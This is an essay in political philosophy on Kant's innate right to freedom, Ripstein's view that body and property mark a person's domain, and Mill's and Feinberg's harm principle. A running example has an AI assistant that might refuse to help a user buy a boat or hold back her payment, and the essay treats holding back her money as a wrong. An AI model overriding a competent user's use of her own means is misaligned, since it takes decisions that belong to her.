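# Kantian independence, a person's own means, and AI assistants

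## Kant's right to freedom and the question about assistants

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant argues in *The Science of Right* (1797) that every human being has exactly one right by birth, a right to freedom, meaning independence from being constrained by other people's choices. The book, which scholars usually call the *Doctrine of Right*, is the first half of Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals* and concerns what people may force one another to do. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein, in *Authority and Coercion* (2004), explains this independence in terms of the things a person acts with. She is free when she alone decides what her body and property are used for. AI assistants, which answer a user's questions or act on her requests, present a new kind of case because they can handle her money and files while a company owns and runs them.

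Mara is a competent adult with some savings. She asks an assistant to help her spend $30,000 of them on a boat, which she intends to sail alone. The assistant could find a boat and arrange the payment. It could also warn her, refuse to help, or hold the payment back. Whose decision is this? One answer might depend on how likely she is to drown and who would suffer if she did. Another might depend on whose means she is using. If the money and the body she will use are her own, then perhaps the decision is hers too, even if a storm is forecast. Mara also uses the assistant, but its provider, the company that owns and runs it, might reply that the assistant never became hers.

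### What one person may compel another to do

Kant divides moral philosophy into right and virtue. "Right" translates the German *Recht*, which covers law and justice as well as rights, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* explains. The division rests on the fact that others can force a person into actions that serve an end but cannot force her to have that end, as Kant writes in *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, his introduction to the doctrine of virtue. Somebody could lock Mara's boat in a shed, but that would not make her care about her own safety. Duties of right concern only outward conduct, and other people may compel a person to perform them, whereas she must constrain herself to fulfill a duty of virtue.

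A duty of right therefore requires no good motive. Kant's example in *General Introduction to the Metaphysic of Morals* is a contractual promise. Keeping it is a duty of right, which the other party may enforce, and a debtor who pays only because he fears the bailiff has still paid in full. If he would have paid even when nobody could make him, that shows virtue, but the duty itself still comes from right. The same distinction applies to criticism of Mara. Her friends may be correct that the plan is vain or reckless, but they would be entitled to stop her only if they could show that she is violating somebody's right. Kant calls an act a wrong only when it violates a right, so a foolish or even harmful act need not be a wrong.

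Kant defines the scope of right at 6:230 (volume and page of the standard German edition). Right concerns how one person's actions can affect another person, and specifically her choice rather than her mere wishes. It does not depend on what either party is trying to achieve. For example, whether a merchant makes a profit on the goods he buys has no bearing on whether the sale was rightful.

Kant distinguishes choice from wish (6:213). A person chooses when her desire comes with the awareness that she can bring its object about by acting, and without that awareness she only wishes. Building on this, Ripstein argues that a person has to take up means towards an end in order to set it, so she needs some means at her disposal. In chains she could think about a voyage, but she could not take any steps towards one. With $30,000 and a boat for sale, Mara can choose to go. An uncle who declines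 to pay for the boat disappoints a wish and does her no wrong, but someone who empties her account takes away means she could use to set ends.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kant's phrase about actions that affect others is loose. It could cover remote effects of what a person does to herself, and it covers kindness as well as injury. Kant does not infer that people may force each other to be kind. If anything, he limits how they may be kind. In the encyclopedia's example, a benefactor who improves someone's property without her permission wrongs her, but one who puts money in a fund for her to draw on as she likes does not. The improvement wrongs her even if it is worth more to her than the money, because the benefactor made a decision that was hers to make.

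### The universal principle and the use of force

Kant also states his universal principle of right at 6:230. In the encyclopedia's translation, an action is rightful when it "can coexist with everyone's freedom in accordance with a universal law", or when the principle behind it leaves room for everyone's freedom of choice in the same way. The test is whether a rule that applied to everybody could permit the action and still leave everybody free. It does not require anyone to have particular feelings. Kant says expressly that a person may be indifferent to another's freedom, or even wish to infringe it, and the other remains free so long as he does nothing outwardly to violate it.

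He derives the right to use force from this principle (6:231). Coercion hinders freedom, but so does a wrong, and force used to stop a wrong counters that hindrance. Kant calls such force "a hindering of a hindrance of freedom" and concludes that it is consistent with the freedom of all under universal laws. Anyone who has a right is therefore already entitled to compel others to respect it, and Kant needs no further argument from deterrence or public benefit.

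Kant's example is a creditor, who may use external compulsion to make a debtor pay. Ripstein stresses that this is a right to compel payment, not a right to punish the debtor for not paying. He thinks most modern writers start from the wrong picture, in which coercion is a penalty the state attaches to bad conduct. Kant starts with two private people, one of whom has something that belongs to the other.

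This justifies force only against a hindrance to freedom, so it does not justify keeping Mara ashore for her own good unless her voyage already interferes with someone else's freedom. Kant holds rulers to the same restriction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he denies in his essay "Theory and Practice" that a state may impose a conception of happiness on its citizens, because the ruler would be treating them as children who cannot tell what is good for them. The argument at 6:231 presupposes that we already know whose things are whose, because otherwise nobody could tell a hindrance from a legitimate use of one's own things.

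### The one innate right

Kant identifies freedom as the right that gives the other rights their purpose (6:237). He defines it as "independence from being constrained by another's choice", so far as this can coexist with everyone else's freedom under a universal law. The right is "innate" in that each human being has it simply by being human, and no contract or purchase creates it.

*Independence and Kant's Positive Conception of Freedom*, a chapter in *Law and Morality in Kant's Political Theory* (2025), offers a better reading of the clause about everyone else's freedom. On this reading, Mara is fully independent of other people's discretion, but she has no right to direct them at her own discretion, just as they have no right to direct her at theirs. The clause seems to say instead that each person gives up part of her freedom to make room for her neighbours.

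Kant draws several consequences from the innate right in the same passage. One is equality, which means that nobody can bind a person to more than she can bind them to in return. Another is that each person is her own master. A third bears on anything that gives advice: people may tell each other what they think, and even tell each other falsehoods, because the hearer decides whether to believe them. Kant makes an exception for falsehoods that directly take something from the hearer, such as a false claim that she has signed a contract. A friend who lectures Mara about drowning, even with bad figures, has not constrained her choice. This permission may not always apply, because Kant assumes that the hearer is in a position to doubt, and that assumption is weaker where the speaker knows far more than the hearer does.

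Scholars disagree about how much the innate right contains. According to the same chapter, Katrin Flikschuh takes it to be a formal precondition for acquiring other rights, with no content of its own. Japa Pallikkathayil thinks it includes a limited right to one's own body. Ripstein and several others treat it as the right that governs the whole system, including property, which is the view the chapter defends. The chapter's evidence is that Kant's pages on the universal principle and on coercion supply every element of the definition before he reaches 6:237. That seems persuasive, and it would explain why he spends only a paragraph on his most important right.

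### Rights that a person has to acquire

Other rights need some act to bring them about, and Kant calls these acquired rights. At 6:247–248 he lists three kinds:

- A right to a thing, such as land or an apple, allows its owner to exclude everyone else from using it even when she is not holding it.
- A right to another person's performance, which arises by contract, allows someone to require a particular act from the one who promised it.
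- A right to a person in a household relation, as between spouses, parents and children, or masters and servants, gives someone a standing claim on another member of the household, and it is the category that commentators have found hardest to defend.

The apple shows why the innate right is not enough. Anyone who wrenches it from Mara's hand interferes with her body, which the innate right already forbids. If she has put it down and walked off, the person who eats it wrongs her only if the apple was still hers when she wasn't holding it. Her savings are like the apple she put down, since she isn't holding that money either. The seller's duty to deliver the boat falls under performances. The assistant is harder to classify, because a program running on Mara's own computer looks like a thing she has, while a subscription looks more like a claim on what the provider does.

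### Options, autonomy and the rule about means

The word "freedom" has other uses, some of them Kant's own, and they lead to different answers about Mara.

On the Kantian view, a person's freedom depends on whether her choices are subject to someone else's discretion, not on whether she gets what she wants. Ripstein rejects the common practice of measuring freedom by the number of options someone has. He gives the example of a slave whose kind master leaves him many choices. The slave is as unfree as any other, because each choice remains at the master's discretion. Mara, by contrast, is no less free if the price of boats doubles. She has fewer options and may have to stay at home, but nobody has begun to decide for her what her money is for.

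Kant's right to freedom concerns external freedom, which is freedom in relation to other people's choices. This differs from freedom of the will, or moral autonomy, by which Kant means that a rational will is subject only to laws it gives itself. It also differs from inner freedom, which he defines as mastery over one's own passions. Mara might buy the boat out of pure vanity, with little or no mastery over her passions, and still be externally free.

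Some commentators draw this line less firmly. Another chapter of *Law and Morality in Kant's Political Theory*, on two conceptions of freedom, criticizes commentators for using "external freedom" variously to mean free choice as such, the ability to move about in space, or the use of one's means without anyone's permission. The chapter distinguishes the capacity to direct one's choice at outward things, as in painting a canvas, from the independence that Kant defines at 6:237, which it interprets narrowly as protection against obligations that other people impose. This brings Kant's politics close to his ethics, since in both a person is bound only by laws that her own reason can accept. But an attacker who hits Mara imposes no obligation on her, so on this reading assault does not directly violate the innate right. The chapter acknowledges the problem, offers an indirect argument against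 assault, and concludes that Kant was mistaken to think his formula entailed such protection on its own. Ripstein's reading avoids this problem, which is a fairly strong reason to prefer it when the question is what others may do with a person's body and money.

The last confusion is with a famous rule from Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, published twelve years earlier, that people must always treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means. The rule permits using others as means if they are also treated as ends. A homeowner who hires someone to repair a house uses the repairer as a means, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant's answer is that the contract treats both of them as ends because the repairer agreed to the work for an end of his own, the money. Unlike the innate right, the rule also covers how a person treats herself. A Kantian could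 therefore accuse Mara of failing in a duty to herself by risking her life for a thrill, but this would give nobody the right to stop her.

Scholars have long disputed whether the innate right nevertheless derives from the *Groundwork*. *The Moral Foundation of Right* treats right as the enforceable part of morality, while Allen Wood and Marcus Willaschek have argued that right has an independent basis. In *Force and Freedom*, Ripstein (2009) warns that readers who expect Kant simply to apply his supreme moral principle to politics will soon be disappointed. The dispute makes little difference to a sale. A seller who sees Mara only as a source of $30,000 may fall short ethically, but he does her no wrong if he delivers the boat they agreed on.

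## Ripstein's view: body and property mark the domain

Suppose another buyer, also with $30,000, had reached the seller an hour before Mara and bought the only boat she could afford. She would have to stay ashore because of him, but few people would say he had wronged her. If Mara had bought the boat and someone had stolen it a week later, she would also have to stay ashore, and nearly everyone would say the thief had wronged her. Ripstein explains the difference by asking whose means each person used. The rival buyer spent his own money, while the thief took Mara's boat. On this view, a person's body and property mark her domain, the set of matters she may decide without answering to any other private person.

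### Purposes and purposiveness

In *Force and Freedom*, Ripstein gives the example of a shopper who wants milk when someone else has bought the last quart in the store. Wright (2022), in *Kantian Freedom as "Purposiveness"*, collects the passages in which Ripstein explains why the shopper has no complaint, and then criticizes the explanation. Ripstein distinguishes a person's purposes from her purposiveness. Her purposes are the ends she has set, such as having milk in her coffee, and her purposiveness is her capacity to set ends and pursue them with her own means. All the other customer did, in Ripstein's phrase, was "change the world in which you act". This frustrated one of the shopper's purposes, but she still has her money and still decides what to spend it on.

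Ripstein thinks many larger disappointments are like this. A man might refuse to work with someone, bring out a product that competes with hers, or take down his own fence and expose her land to the wind, which could cost her a crop. Ripstein notes that the law gives no compensation in such cases, even when the loss is substantial. In *Property and Sovereignty*, Ripstein (2017) adds that affecting people and wronging them differ in kind, so a bigger effect is not by itself closer to a wrong.

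Ripstein's view protects the capacity to set purposes rather than the purposes themselves, even though people care about their purposes, because purposes can conflict. Two shoppers who both want the last quart of milk cannot both have it. If each had a right to succeed, whoever got there first would wrong the other, and somebody would have to decide whose purpose mattered more. Their purposiveness doesn't conflict in this way, since both can be in full charge of their own money even though one of them goes home without milk. Kant's definition of the innate right needs something like this, because it requires each person's independence to be compatible with everyone else's. The argument takes for granted whose money it is and who may sell the milk, and several critics, including Wright, object that this makes it circular.

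### Injuring and using

Ripstein recognizes two ways of violating someone's independence. One is to injure her means, by restraining or damaging them. If someone handcuffs a pianist or breaks her fingers, she can no longer choose to play. The other is to use her means for an end she has not adopted, which Ripstein calls "usurping" them. In the earlier *Authority and Coercion*, he listed three ways: depriving someone of her means, making her pursue ends she does not share, and using her means to pursue them. His later two-way division seems to cover the same cases.

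In *Private Wrongs* (2016), Ripstein applies the distinction to tort law, the branch of law that lets people sue over wrongs such as assault and careless driving. Battery and trespass are "use-based" wrongs, in which someone misuses another's body or property, and car accidents are typical "damage-based" wrongs. According to the University of Toronto's page for the book, Ripstein holds that negligence injures people by imposing risks on them in ways inconsistent with their independence, so damage alone is not enough. Some such limit on which risks count as wrongs seems necessary, because all driving puts other people at some risk, and if that alone were a wrong, nobody could drive without committing one.

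The clearest case of using a person without injuring them is a dentist who secretly fluoridates the teeth of a patient who campaigns against fluoridation. If he is right about fluoride, the procedure is painless, and her teeth end up healthier, she has suffered no loss. So if wrongs were a kind of loss, she would have no complaint. Ripstein thinks the dentist still wronged her, because he decided what to do with her teeth.

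The benefit does not excuse the dentist. A benefit can make up for a loss, as when someone breaks a cup and replaces it with a better one, but the patient's complaint was never about a loss. A second dentist who argued with her for an hour until she gave in would leave her teeth in exactly the same condition, yet he would not wrong her, because she would have made the decision. The first dentist is not excused by her sitting in his chair willingly either, because she had agreed only to the treatment they had discussed, and he knew that she would have refused this one.

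Ripstein concludes that usurping is the more basic violation. The dentist did no damage, so an account that began with damage would miss that case. Starting with who decides can explain both cases, because breaking the pianist's fingers also takes a decision away from her. Ripstein says much the same about someone who rummages through another person's home, and *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006) extends the point to a trespass that does no damage.

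Threats are harder to fit into this scheme. Wright imagines a gunman who orders somebody to dance. Ripstein sometimes describes such wrongs as choosing another person's purposes for her, and Wright replies that no threat can do this. The dancer's purpose is to stay alive, and dancing is only her means. Wright relies on Kant's point that others can force a person to act but not to adopt an end (6:381). He proposes instead that a threat wrongs someone by wrongfully restricting her options.

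Wright is correct about the wording, but the objection is weaker against the formula about means, on which a person is independent when nobody else decides what she will use her means for. The gunman decides that the dancer's body will be used for his entertainment, whatever she is thinking about while she dances. Wright's alternative is also incomplete. A shop that raises its prices restricts its customers' options too, so we would still need a way to identify the wrongful restrictions, which Ripstein's account of means was supposed to provide.

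### The body and things outside it

A person has a right to her own body without doing anything to acquire it. *The Body in Kant's Doctrine of Right* (Hasan 2023) approaches the body's place in Kant's theory through two arguments, one from agency and one from right. The argument from agency relies on Kant's distinction between choice and wish. Mara cannot set any end without her body, since even ordering a boat by telephone takes a voice and a hand. If someone else could decide what her body was for, she would have no choices of her own for other rights to protect. The argument from right considers how different people's choices can be united. The body comes early here too, because people meet one another as bodies in space before they own anything.

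Unlike her body, Mara's boat is off limits to everyone else even when she is nowhere near it, as is the apple she put down. This restricts other people in a way that her merely existing does not, so some event has to connect the boat to her, such as a purchase from its previous owner. Ripstein notes that the answer to "why do you get to decide?" is therefore historical. Mara is in charge of the boat because she acquired it from someone with good title, whether or not she is the best sailor on the coast.

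Ripstein extends the innate right from the body to things. He starts from the claim that no person is in charge of another, and argues that this relation is formal, meaning that it does not depend on what either person is trying to do. If people can have things at all, the same relation applies to those things, and it becomes the ordinary rule that one must not use or interfere with another's possessions without permission. He calls this rule the naive norm of property and admits that his justification for it is naive too, since it describes a relation between people without deriving that relation from some further good.

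The relation also survives a sale. When the seller transfers the boat to Mara, the neighbours must still leave it alone, but now because it is hers rather than his. Ripstein remarks that people's duties do not have to be created from scratch whenever somebody buys a newspaper. Mara's body is also part of her domain, but she can't transfer it as she can the boat. Kant says (6:270) that a human being is his own master but not his own owner, because he is accountable for the humanity in his own person.

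In *Ripstein on Private Authority*, the legal philosopher John Gardner has doubts about the phrase "in charge". He points out that even if nobody else is in charge of Mara, it doesn't follow that she is, because perhaps nobody is. Ripstein's answer, which Gardner finds in *Private Wrongs*, is that he is talking only about how people stand to each other, not about a special relationship each person has with herself. That answer is enough for the question about Mara, which is only about what other people may do.

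### Property without an internal norm

Some positions come with a standard for using them. A judge who decides a case to please a friend has failed as a judge. Ripstein calls such a standard an internal norm, and he argues that property has "no internal norm". An owner can use her property for any purpose, subject only to restrictions from outside. If Mara has an umbrella in the rain, she decides whether a stranger may share it, and her decision stands even if her only reason is that she dislikes his hat. *Private Wrongs* describes authority over one's body and property in the same way, in a passage Gardner quotes: "What you say goes simply because of your say-so".

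Some writers have compared ownership to a minor public office. Ripstein objects that an office carries a mandate, and "do whatever you want" is not a mandate. He grants that older forms of landholding did carry one, since the holder had to preserve the land. A modern owner has no such duty to the thing itself. Mara could sail her boat, fill it with soil and grow tomatoes in it, or break it up for firewood.

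The owner also need not serve anyone else's purposes. This follows from the difference between misfeasance, doing something to another person or to what is hers, and nonfeasance, failing to do something for her. Mara commits misfeasance if she rams a neighbour's dinghy, but leaving her own boat at the mooring when the neighbour would love to borrow it is only nonfeasance, which is not a wrong. Benson's *Misfeasance as an Organizing Normative Idea in Private Law* argues that this distinction is normative and not just the factual one between acts and omissions. For example, a driver who runs somebody over because he failed to brake commits misfeasance, even though failing to brake is an omission.

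An assistant's refusal to look for a boat would seem to be nonfeasance, as long as nobody has promised Mara that it would be done. Moving her savings out of her reach would be misfeasance.

Ripstein accepts the harsh consequence that, as far as private right goes, an owner need not use her property even to preserve another person's life. Kant can still condemn the refusal under his doctrine of virtue. The owner's authority is also purely negative. Mara can forbid her neighbour to board the boat, but owning it gives her no power to make him scrub it.

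In Ripstein's view, the rule has a simple basis, even though it allows so much waste and selfishness. Nobody else is in charge of the owner or her things. He argues that two common justifications for property can't explain the rule. If property served the owner's autonomy by giving her resources for self-development, she ought to have to give up a spare rope to save a drowning man, whose autonomy will otherwise end. If the purpose were to put useful things to better use, a better sailor would have a claim on Mara's boat.

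Gardner thinks this dismisses wisdom too quickly. He agrees that unwise decisions can be binding. Someone who gets a giant squid tattooed across his face, or leaves his cash in trust with a gambling-addicted cousin, has still settled what others may do with his face and his cash. But Gardner suggests that a system of private property might be justified because, as a whole, it leads to fewer foolish and cruel uses of things than the alternatives. Owners would keep their wide authority, with some checks, as long as this remained true. If it stopped being true, the system should change, all else being equal.

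This disagreement matters a good deal for Mara. If an adviser reliably spent people's savings better than they did, Gardner would count that as some reason to reduce their authority over their savings. He need not favour the change, since he thinks it is sometimes more important for people to act freely than wisely. Ripstein would not count the adviser's record as a reason at all. He shows fairly convincingly that results cannot justify the rule in its familiar form. He does not show that this form is correct, so someone willing to give it up for better results can still side with Gardner.

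### Paternal government

Kant's argument about force already implies that nobody is entitled to keep Mara ashore for her own good. On Ripstein's account, anyone who did so would also wrong her, even if the boat were certain to sink, because they would be restraining her body or property for an end she has not adopted, namely her safety as they understand it.

The argument assumes that Mara can set ends for herself, so it does not apply in the same way to a small child or to someone delirious with fever. It does not assume that she is the best judge of her own interests. If it did, it would weaken whenever an expert's or a machine's judgement turned out to be better than hers. The dentist's judgement was better, but that did not justify what he did. Mara's friends may still warn her, plead with her, or refuse to lend her a life raft.

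Kant applies the same principle to the state in "Theory and Practice" (8:290–291), where he says that rulers may not impose a conception of happiness. He says a government that cares for its people as a father cares for his children would be the greatest despotism imaginable. As a historical example of the view Kant opposed, Ripstein cites *The Trew Law of Free Monarchies* (1598), in which King James describes a king as a natural father to all his subjects.

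When Kant calls a kind government worse than a cruel one, he is judging the form of the relationship between ruler and subjects. Subjects who wait for the ruler to judge how they should be happy have nothing left to decide for themselves, and they depend on his goodness to be happy at all. They resemble Ripstein's slave with the kind master. Kant contrasts this with a "patriotic" government, which treats its subjects as members of a commonwealth with rights of their own.

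### Finnis's challenge

John Finnis, a legal philosopher in the tradition of Thomas Aquinas, argued in *Legal Enforcement of "Duties to Oneself"* (1987) that Kant's theory does not yield the limits modern liberals want to draw from it. He was criticizing writers who invoked Kantian autonomy and respect for persons to oppose laws that enforce morality. One of them, David Richards, published a reply the same year.

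Finnis's case is strongest on the meaning of "autonomy". Modern liberals often use the word to mean that a person shapes her life by her own idea of the good. For Kant, the moral law that an autonomous will gives itself includes strict duties to oneself. In the Doctrine of Virtue he condemns suicide, drunkenness and sexual vice as violations of the humanity in one's own person. So a liberal cannot infer from Kant's respect for autonomy alone that we must respect a choice to degrade oneself. Kant might think such a choice showed a lack of autonomy.

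The universal principle of right may not help either, because a statute that banned getting drunk at home would bind all citizens equally and so could look like a universal law. Some of Kant's own legal opinions are also far from liberal. He lets the police suppress public prostitution and begging as offences against decency (6:325), and he would expel people from civil society for bestiality (6:363).

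The best reply begins by conceding the point about autonomy, which Ripstein's argument doesn't need because it rests on external freedom and not on how well anyone governs herself. The universal principle also requires that a rule leave everyone free, not just that it bind everyone alike. A man drinking alone at home hinders nobody, so a ban on his drinking fails the test even if it applies to every citizen, just as a law imprisoning everybody would. The passage on paternal government confirms that Kant saw this consequence, at least where happiness was concerned.

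Some passages in Kant remain awkward for this view. He justifies policing decency on the ground that offences against it make a people harder to govern by law. That is the right kind of reason, though it is weak and would be easy to abuse. There seems to be no comparable defence of the punishment for bestiality, and it is better to admit that Kant misapplied his own principle there. Finnis is therefore right that Kant was not a modern liberal and that his idea of autonomy does not make him one. But the principle of right still rules out forcing a competent adult to be prudent.

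Finnis is concerned with what legislatures may prohibit. Even if he is right about the state, it would not follow that a neighbour, a bank or a software company may enforce Mara's duties to herself.

### Other people's rights, taxes and rightful honour

Mara's authority ends where another person's begins. She may sail her boat anywhere she has a right to go, but not through someone's fishing nets, and she may not use a neighbour's mooring because hers is inconvenient. These limits don't reduce her independence, since she never had a right to decide what other people's things were for. The wrong is less obvious when owners use their property to harass a neighbour out of spite. Ripstein locates it in the means they use, which conflict with the neighbour's use of his own land, and not in their malicious purpose.

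The state can demand more of an owner than any neighbour could. Ripstein says that it may tax property and transactions, make owners shovel the public sidewalk, and conscript people to fight forest fires. He argues that these powers are consistent with the claim that an owner need not serve anyone else's ends, because that claim concerns private persons and their private purposes. The state acts for everyone, by providing a condition in which public institutions make, apply and enforce the law. Without that condition, each person's rights would depend on her neighbours' private judgment. Public office therefore has an internal norm, and an official who uses his powers for a purpose outside his mandate does wrong even if he means to help the public.

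Kant puts support for the poor under this heading. The government may tax the wealthy to maintain people who cannot provide for themselves, and need not rely on voluntary gifts (6:326). He also allows laws that promote prosperity when they help to secure the rightful condition, though not as the state's purpose (8:298). So a state could tax the sale of Mara's boat, or require lights on it so that other vessels can see it at night, but it could not keep her ashore simply because it thought she would be happier there. Some cases between these will be disputed, such as a rule that solo sailors must carry a rescue beacon, which an official might defend by citing the cost and danger of public rescues. Much depends on whether courts can distinguish a public reason like this from a disguised paternal one.

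A company could not claim these powers just because it had the public good in mind. Ripstein argues that a private association has only the powers its members transfer to it, and that no private person has the power to make law for everyone. A legislature can give private firms public duties, as legislatures have long done with common carriers, but the authority for those duties comes from the legislature.

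The remaining limit concerns what Mara may do with herself. Kant calls it rightful honour (6:236) and sums it up in the command not to make oneself a mere means for others but to be at the same time an end for them. Ripstein connects this command with the wrongfulness of slavery, which he regards as, in an important sense, Kant's starting point. Rightful honour looks at first like paternalism after all, because it forbids Mara to sell her body even though her body is hers to use for any purpose.

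Kant answers (6:330) that nobody can contract into a dependence in which she ceases to be a person, because only a person can make a contract. If Mara sold herself into slavery, she would no longer be a person who could owe her buyer anything under the agreement. The buyer would acquire no right and would have to rely on force. The contract is void because it purports to create a right that nobody can have, so a court that refuses to enforce it takes away nothing the buyer ever owned. Kant's argument does not depend on selling oneself being imprudent, or on anyone having to protect Mara from her own bad judgment. Rightful honour restricts what others can acquire from her but does not license anyone to supervise how she lives. It therefore supports Finnis less than it first seems to, even though Kant lists the right of humanity in one's own person among the duties of right (6:240).

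Kant is not consistent about slavery. On the same page he says that a criminal can lose his dignity as a citizen and become a mere tool of someone else's choice, which is hard to reconcile with a right that people have simply by being human. His view of ordinary work is more useful. He says a person may hire herself out, but only for work of a definite kind and amount, as a day labourer does, because an employer who could demand unlimited labour would in effect be her master.

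The same distinction would apply if Mara wanted help with her money. She could let a broker manage her savings for a year, within agreed limits, and still decide what they were for. But a contract that gave him permanent control of her savings, her body and every later decision would not be an exercise of her authority, and on Kant's reasoning he could not hold her to it.

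## The harm view: effects on others mark the domain

On the harm view, Mara may decide any matter for herself as long as her decision does not harm other people, and this limit marks her domain. If a stranger had been aboard her boat, the first thing to find out is whether he damaged it. Most people would probably start there too. Ripstein first asks whose means a person used, and only then how things turned out.

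### Mill's principle and Feinberg's account of harm

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the view its classic statement in *On Liberty* (1859). He writes that anyone may rightfully use power over a member of a civilized community against his will only "to prevent harm to others". The person's own good, physical or moral, "is not a sufficient warrant". Mill applies this to the pressure of public opinion as well as the law, but he allows people to reason and plead with someone they think foolish.

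Ribeiro (2017), in *A Pluralist Case for the Harm Principle*, separates two claims in Mill's statement. The first is that preventing harm to others is a good, though not always conclusive, ground for restricting freedom. The second is that neither the immorality of an act nor the harm it does to the agent is a good ground for restricting freedom. The second claim protects Mara, but Ribeiro doubts that any single argument supports all of it. Equal respect for citizens would protect choices that reflect a reasonable idea of how to live, but people also act thoughtlessly or from weakness of will. If Mara wants the boat on a whim, equal respect may not protect her choice. Ribeiro therefore adds other arguments, including that good conduct has no moral worth when it is forced. Ripstein doesn't need several arguments, because on his view it doesn't matter why she wants the boat.

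The American philosopher Joel Feinberg did the most to work out what "harm" should mean here. In *Harm to Others* (1984), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*, he holds that preventing harm to people other than the actor is always a good reason for a criminal law, if the law would be effective and probably no equally effective means would do less damage to other values. He also accepted preventing serious offence as a good reason.

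For Feinberg, a harm in the relevant sense sets back someone's interests, meaning the things she has a stake in, such as her health or her income, and also violates her rights. A shop that takes all its rival's customers may ruin the rival, but it has not harmed her in this sense, because she had no right to those customers. Mill reaches the same result in the last chapter of *On Liberty*. He says that whoever wins a competitive examination gains by other people's loss, but the losers have no claim unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. So neither Feinberg nor Mill has to condemn the buyer who reached the seller an hour before Mara.

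The reference to rights also helps settle what we should compare someone's condition with when we say she is worse off. Edwards, in *Harm Principles* (2014), imagines a doctor who maliciously gives a feverish patient a drug that prolongs the fever. The patient is no worse off than he was a moment earlier. If a second doctor would otherwise have poisoned him, he may be better off than he would have been without the drug. But he is worse off than he was entitled to be, so comparing his condition with his entitlements gives the right answer. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson has proposed another test that also works here and does not mention rights. We ask what the drug itself kept the patient from, and the answer is recovery.

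### The case for asking about harm first

The harm view easily explains why some wrongs are much worse than others. A man who pushes past a pianist and a man who breaks her fingers both interfere with her body without her permission. Breaking her fingers is far more serious, and the obvious explanation is the effect on the rest of her life. Ripstein can reply that broken fingers take more decisions away from her, which is true, but this seems an indirect way of saying that she has been badly hurt.

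There is also a practical argument, which Edwards calls the argument from clumsiness. Criminal law itself does a lot of harm. Prisoners may suffer abuse or lose their careers, their families suffer with them, courts convict some innocent people, and cautious citizens avoid lawful activities for fear of prosecution. Legislators can't control where most of this harm falls, and some of it will certainly fall on people who don't deserve it. So it seems reasonable to demand that criminal law prevent harm, and not merely achieve some other good.

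A more ambitious argument concerns what entitles the state to coerce anyone. Perhaps it may coerce people only when their conduct would give someone else a grievance, and perhaps conduct gives someone a grievance only if it harms her or puts her at risk. Ripstein could accept something close to the first step. He rejects the second because the dentist's patient had a grievance even though she was no worse off.

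### The nap

Shortly after stating the harm principle, Mill writes that "over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign". In *Beyond the Harm Principle*, Ripstein argues that anyone who takes this claim seriously has to abandon the harm principle. He replaces it with what he calls the sovereignty principle, under which the state may prohibit conduct only where it violates another person's independence.

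Ripstein's main example is a trespass. In Edwards's retelling, someone enters another person's home without permission, takes a nap in the bed and leaves. Nobody finds out, and the visit has no discernible effects. The visitor has wronged the owner even though she has lost nothing. Ripstein thinks any plausible liberalism would allow the state to punish such conduct, so harm cannot be a requirement for punishment. Ruinous competition is the converse case, since the ruined competitor suffers a loss but is not wronged. Feinberg's definition of harm already excludes such losses, so the argument against him depends on the trespass example.

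Cases like the nap also arise outside property law. Archard (2014) discusses a swab taken from inside someone's mouth without consent. He argues that the swab does not in itself violate autonomy, because respect for autonomy is required only in critical life choices, but that it is wrongful as a bodily trespass. He also criticizes the idea that a person is sovereign over her body, so he accepts a verdict much like Ripstein's without accepting Ripstein's explanation. Gardner always found the word "sovereignty" somewhat inflationary, and he notes that Ripstein uses "authority" instead in *Private Wrongs*.

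The year after it published Ripstein's article, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* printed an exchange about it. *Harm versus sovereignty* (Bird 2007) replied to Ripstein, and his short rejoinder, *Legal moralism and the harm principle* (Ripstein 2007), followed directly after it. Legal moralism is the view that the immorality of an act can itself be a reason for the law to forbid it. It is an obvious worry for anyone who gives up harm as the limit, because if the state may punish a nap that hurt nobody, it is unclear why it may not also punish harmless private vice.

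In Ripstein's original article, the sovereignty principle is supposed to be a narrow basis for state power that excludes all other bases. The napper used somebody else's bed, whereas the man drinking alone at home, in the reply to Finnis, used only his own things. This distinction keeps moralism out as long as "independence" covers only a person's own body and property. If it also covered, say, an interest in living among virtuous neighbours, the sovereignty principle would protect no more liberty than moralism does.

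### An interest in exclusive control

A defender of the harm principle can also deny that the nap was harmless. Homeowners have an interest in controlling who uses their homes, and the visitor set that interest back even though the owner never learned of the visit. Feinberg's account allows this reply because, as Edwards notes, an unnoticed trespass to land can set back an interest in Feinberg's sense without reducing the owner's prospects in life.

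This gets the right verdict on the nap, but it is not clear that harm explains the verdict. Control over a home might matter because it lets people sleep soundly, keep secrets and make plans. In that case the undetected visit did not set back the owner's interest, since she slept just as well the next night. Alternatively, the interest might be in deciding who sleeps there. The visitor did set back that interest, but only in the sense that he used her bed without her permission, which is what Ripstein objected to.

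The interest in control also seems to need ownership to limit it. The owner of the only café on a street might care more about who else sells coffee there than most people care about their spare beds, but a new café doesn't harm her in the relevant sense. It is hard to see what distinguishes her interest from a homeowner's, except that the homeowner owns the bed and she doesn't own the street.

Edwards reports that the legal philosopher Antony Duff has presented this as a dilemma. Defenders of the harm principle can redefine harm so that the nap counts, which makes the principle vacuous, or they can make an exception for the nap, in which case harm is no longer a limit.

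Tahzib, in *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, reaches a similar conclusion from the philosopher Joseph Raz's suggestion that one can harm a person by denying him what is due to him. To apply that definition we must already know what is due to whom, so the theory that tells us this provides nearly all the explanation, and the idea of harm adds little. Tahzib points out that if the state owes people protection from their own weakness of will, a legislature that fails to require seatbelts harms them, and the harm principle permits a paternalistic law. An inquisitor could make the same argument about saving souls, so Tahzib adds that the underlying theory must be at least minimally plausible. He accepts this way of understanding the harm principle, but suspects that we would do better to argue directly about the underlying theories.

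Defining harm without reference to rights may not help. Holtug (2002) considers several definitions based on welfare and finds that none produces a plausible harm principle. If any negative effect on a person counts as harm, the principle protects too little liberty. He thinks the moralized definitions fail as well.

In the nap case, then, the harm view does seem to count a violation of sovereignty as a harm. This supports Ripstein only to a limited extent, because a harm principle that takes its content from a theory of rights could take it from John Rawls or a libertarian as easily as from Kant. Interests also still matter, even if rights determine what counts as a wrong. A burglar who naps and a burglar who destroys the family photographs have both violated the owner's rights, but we have to consider her interests to say how much worse the second burglar is.

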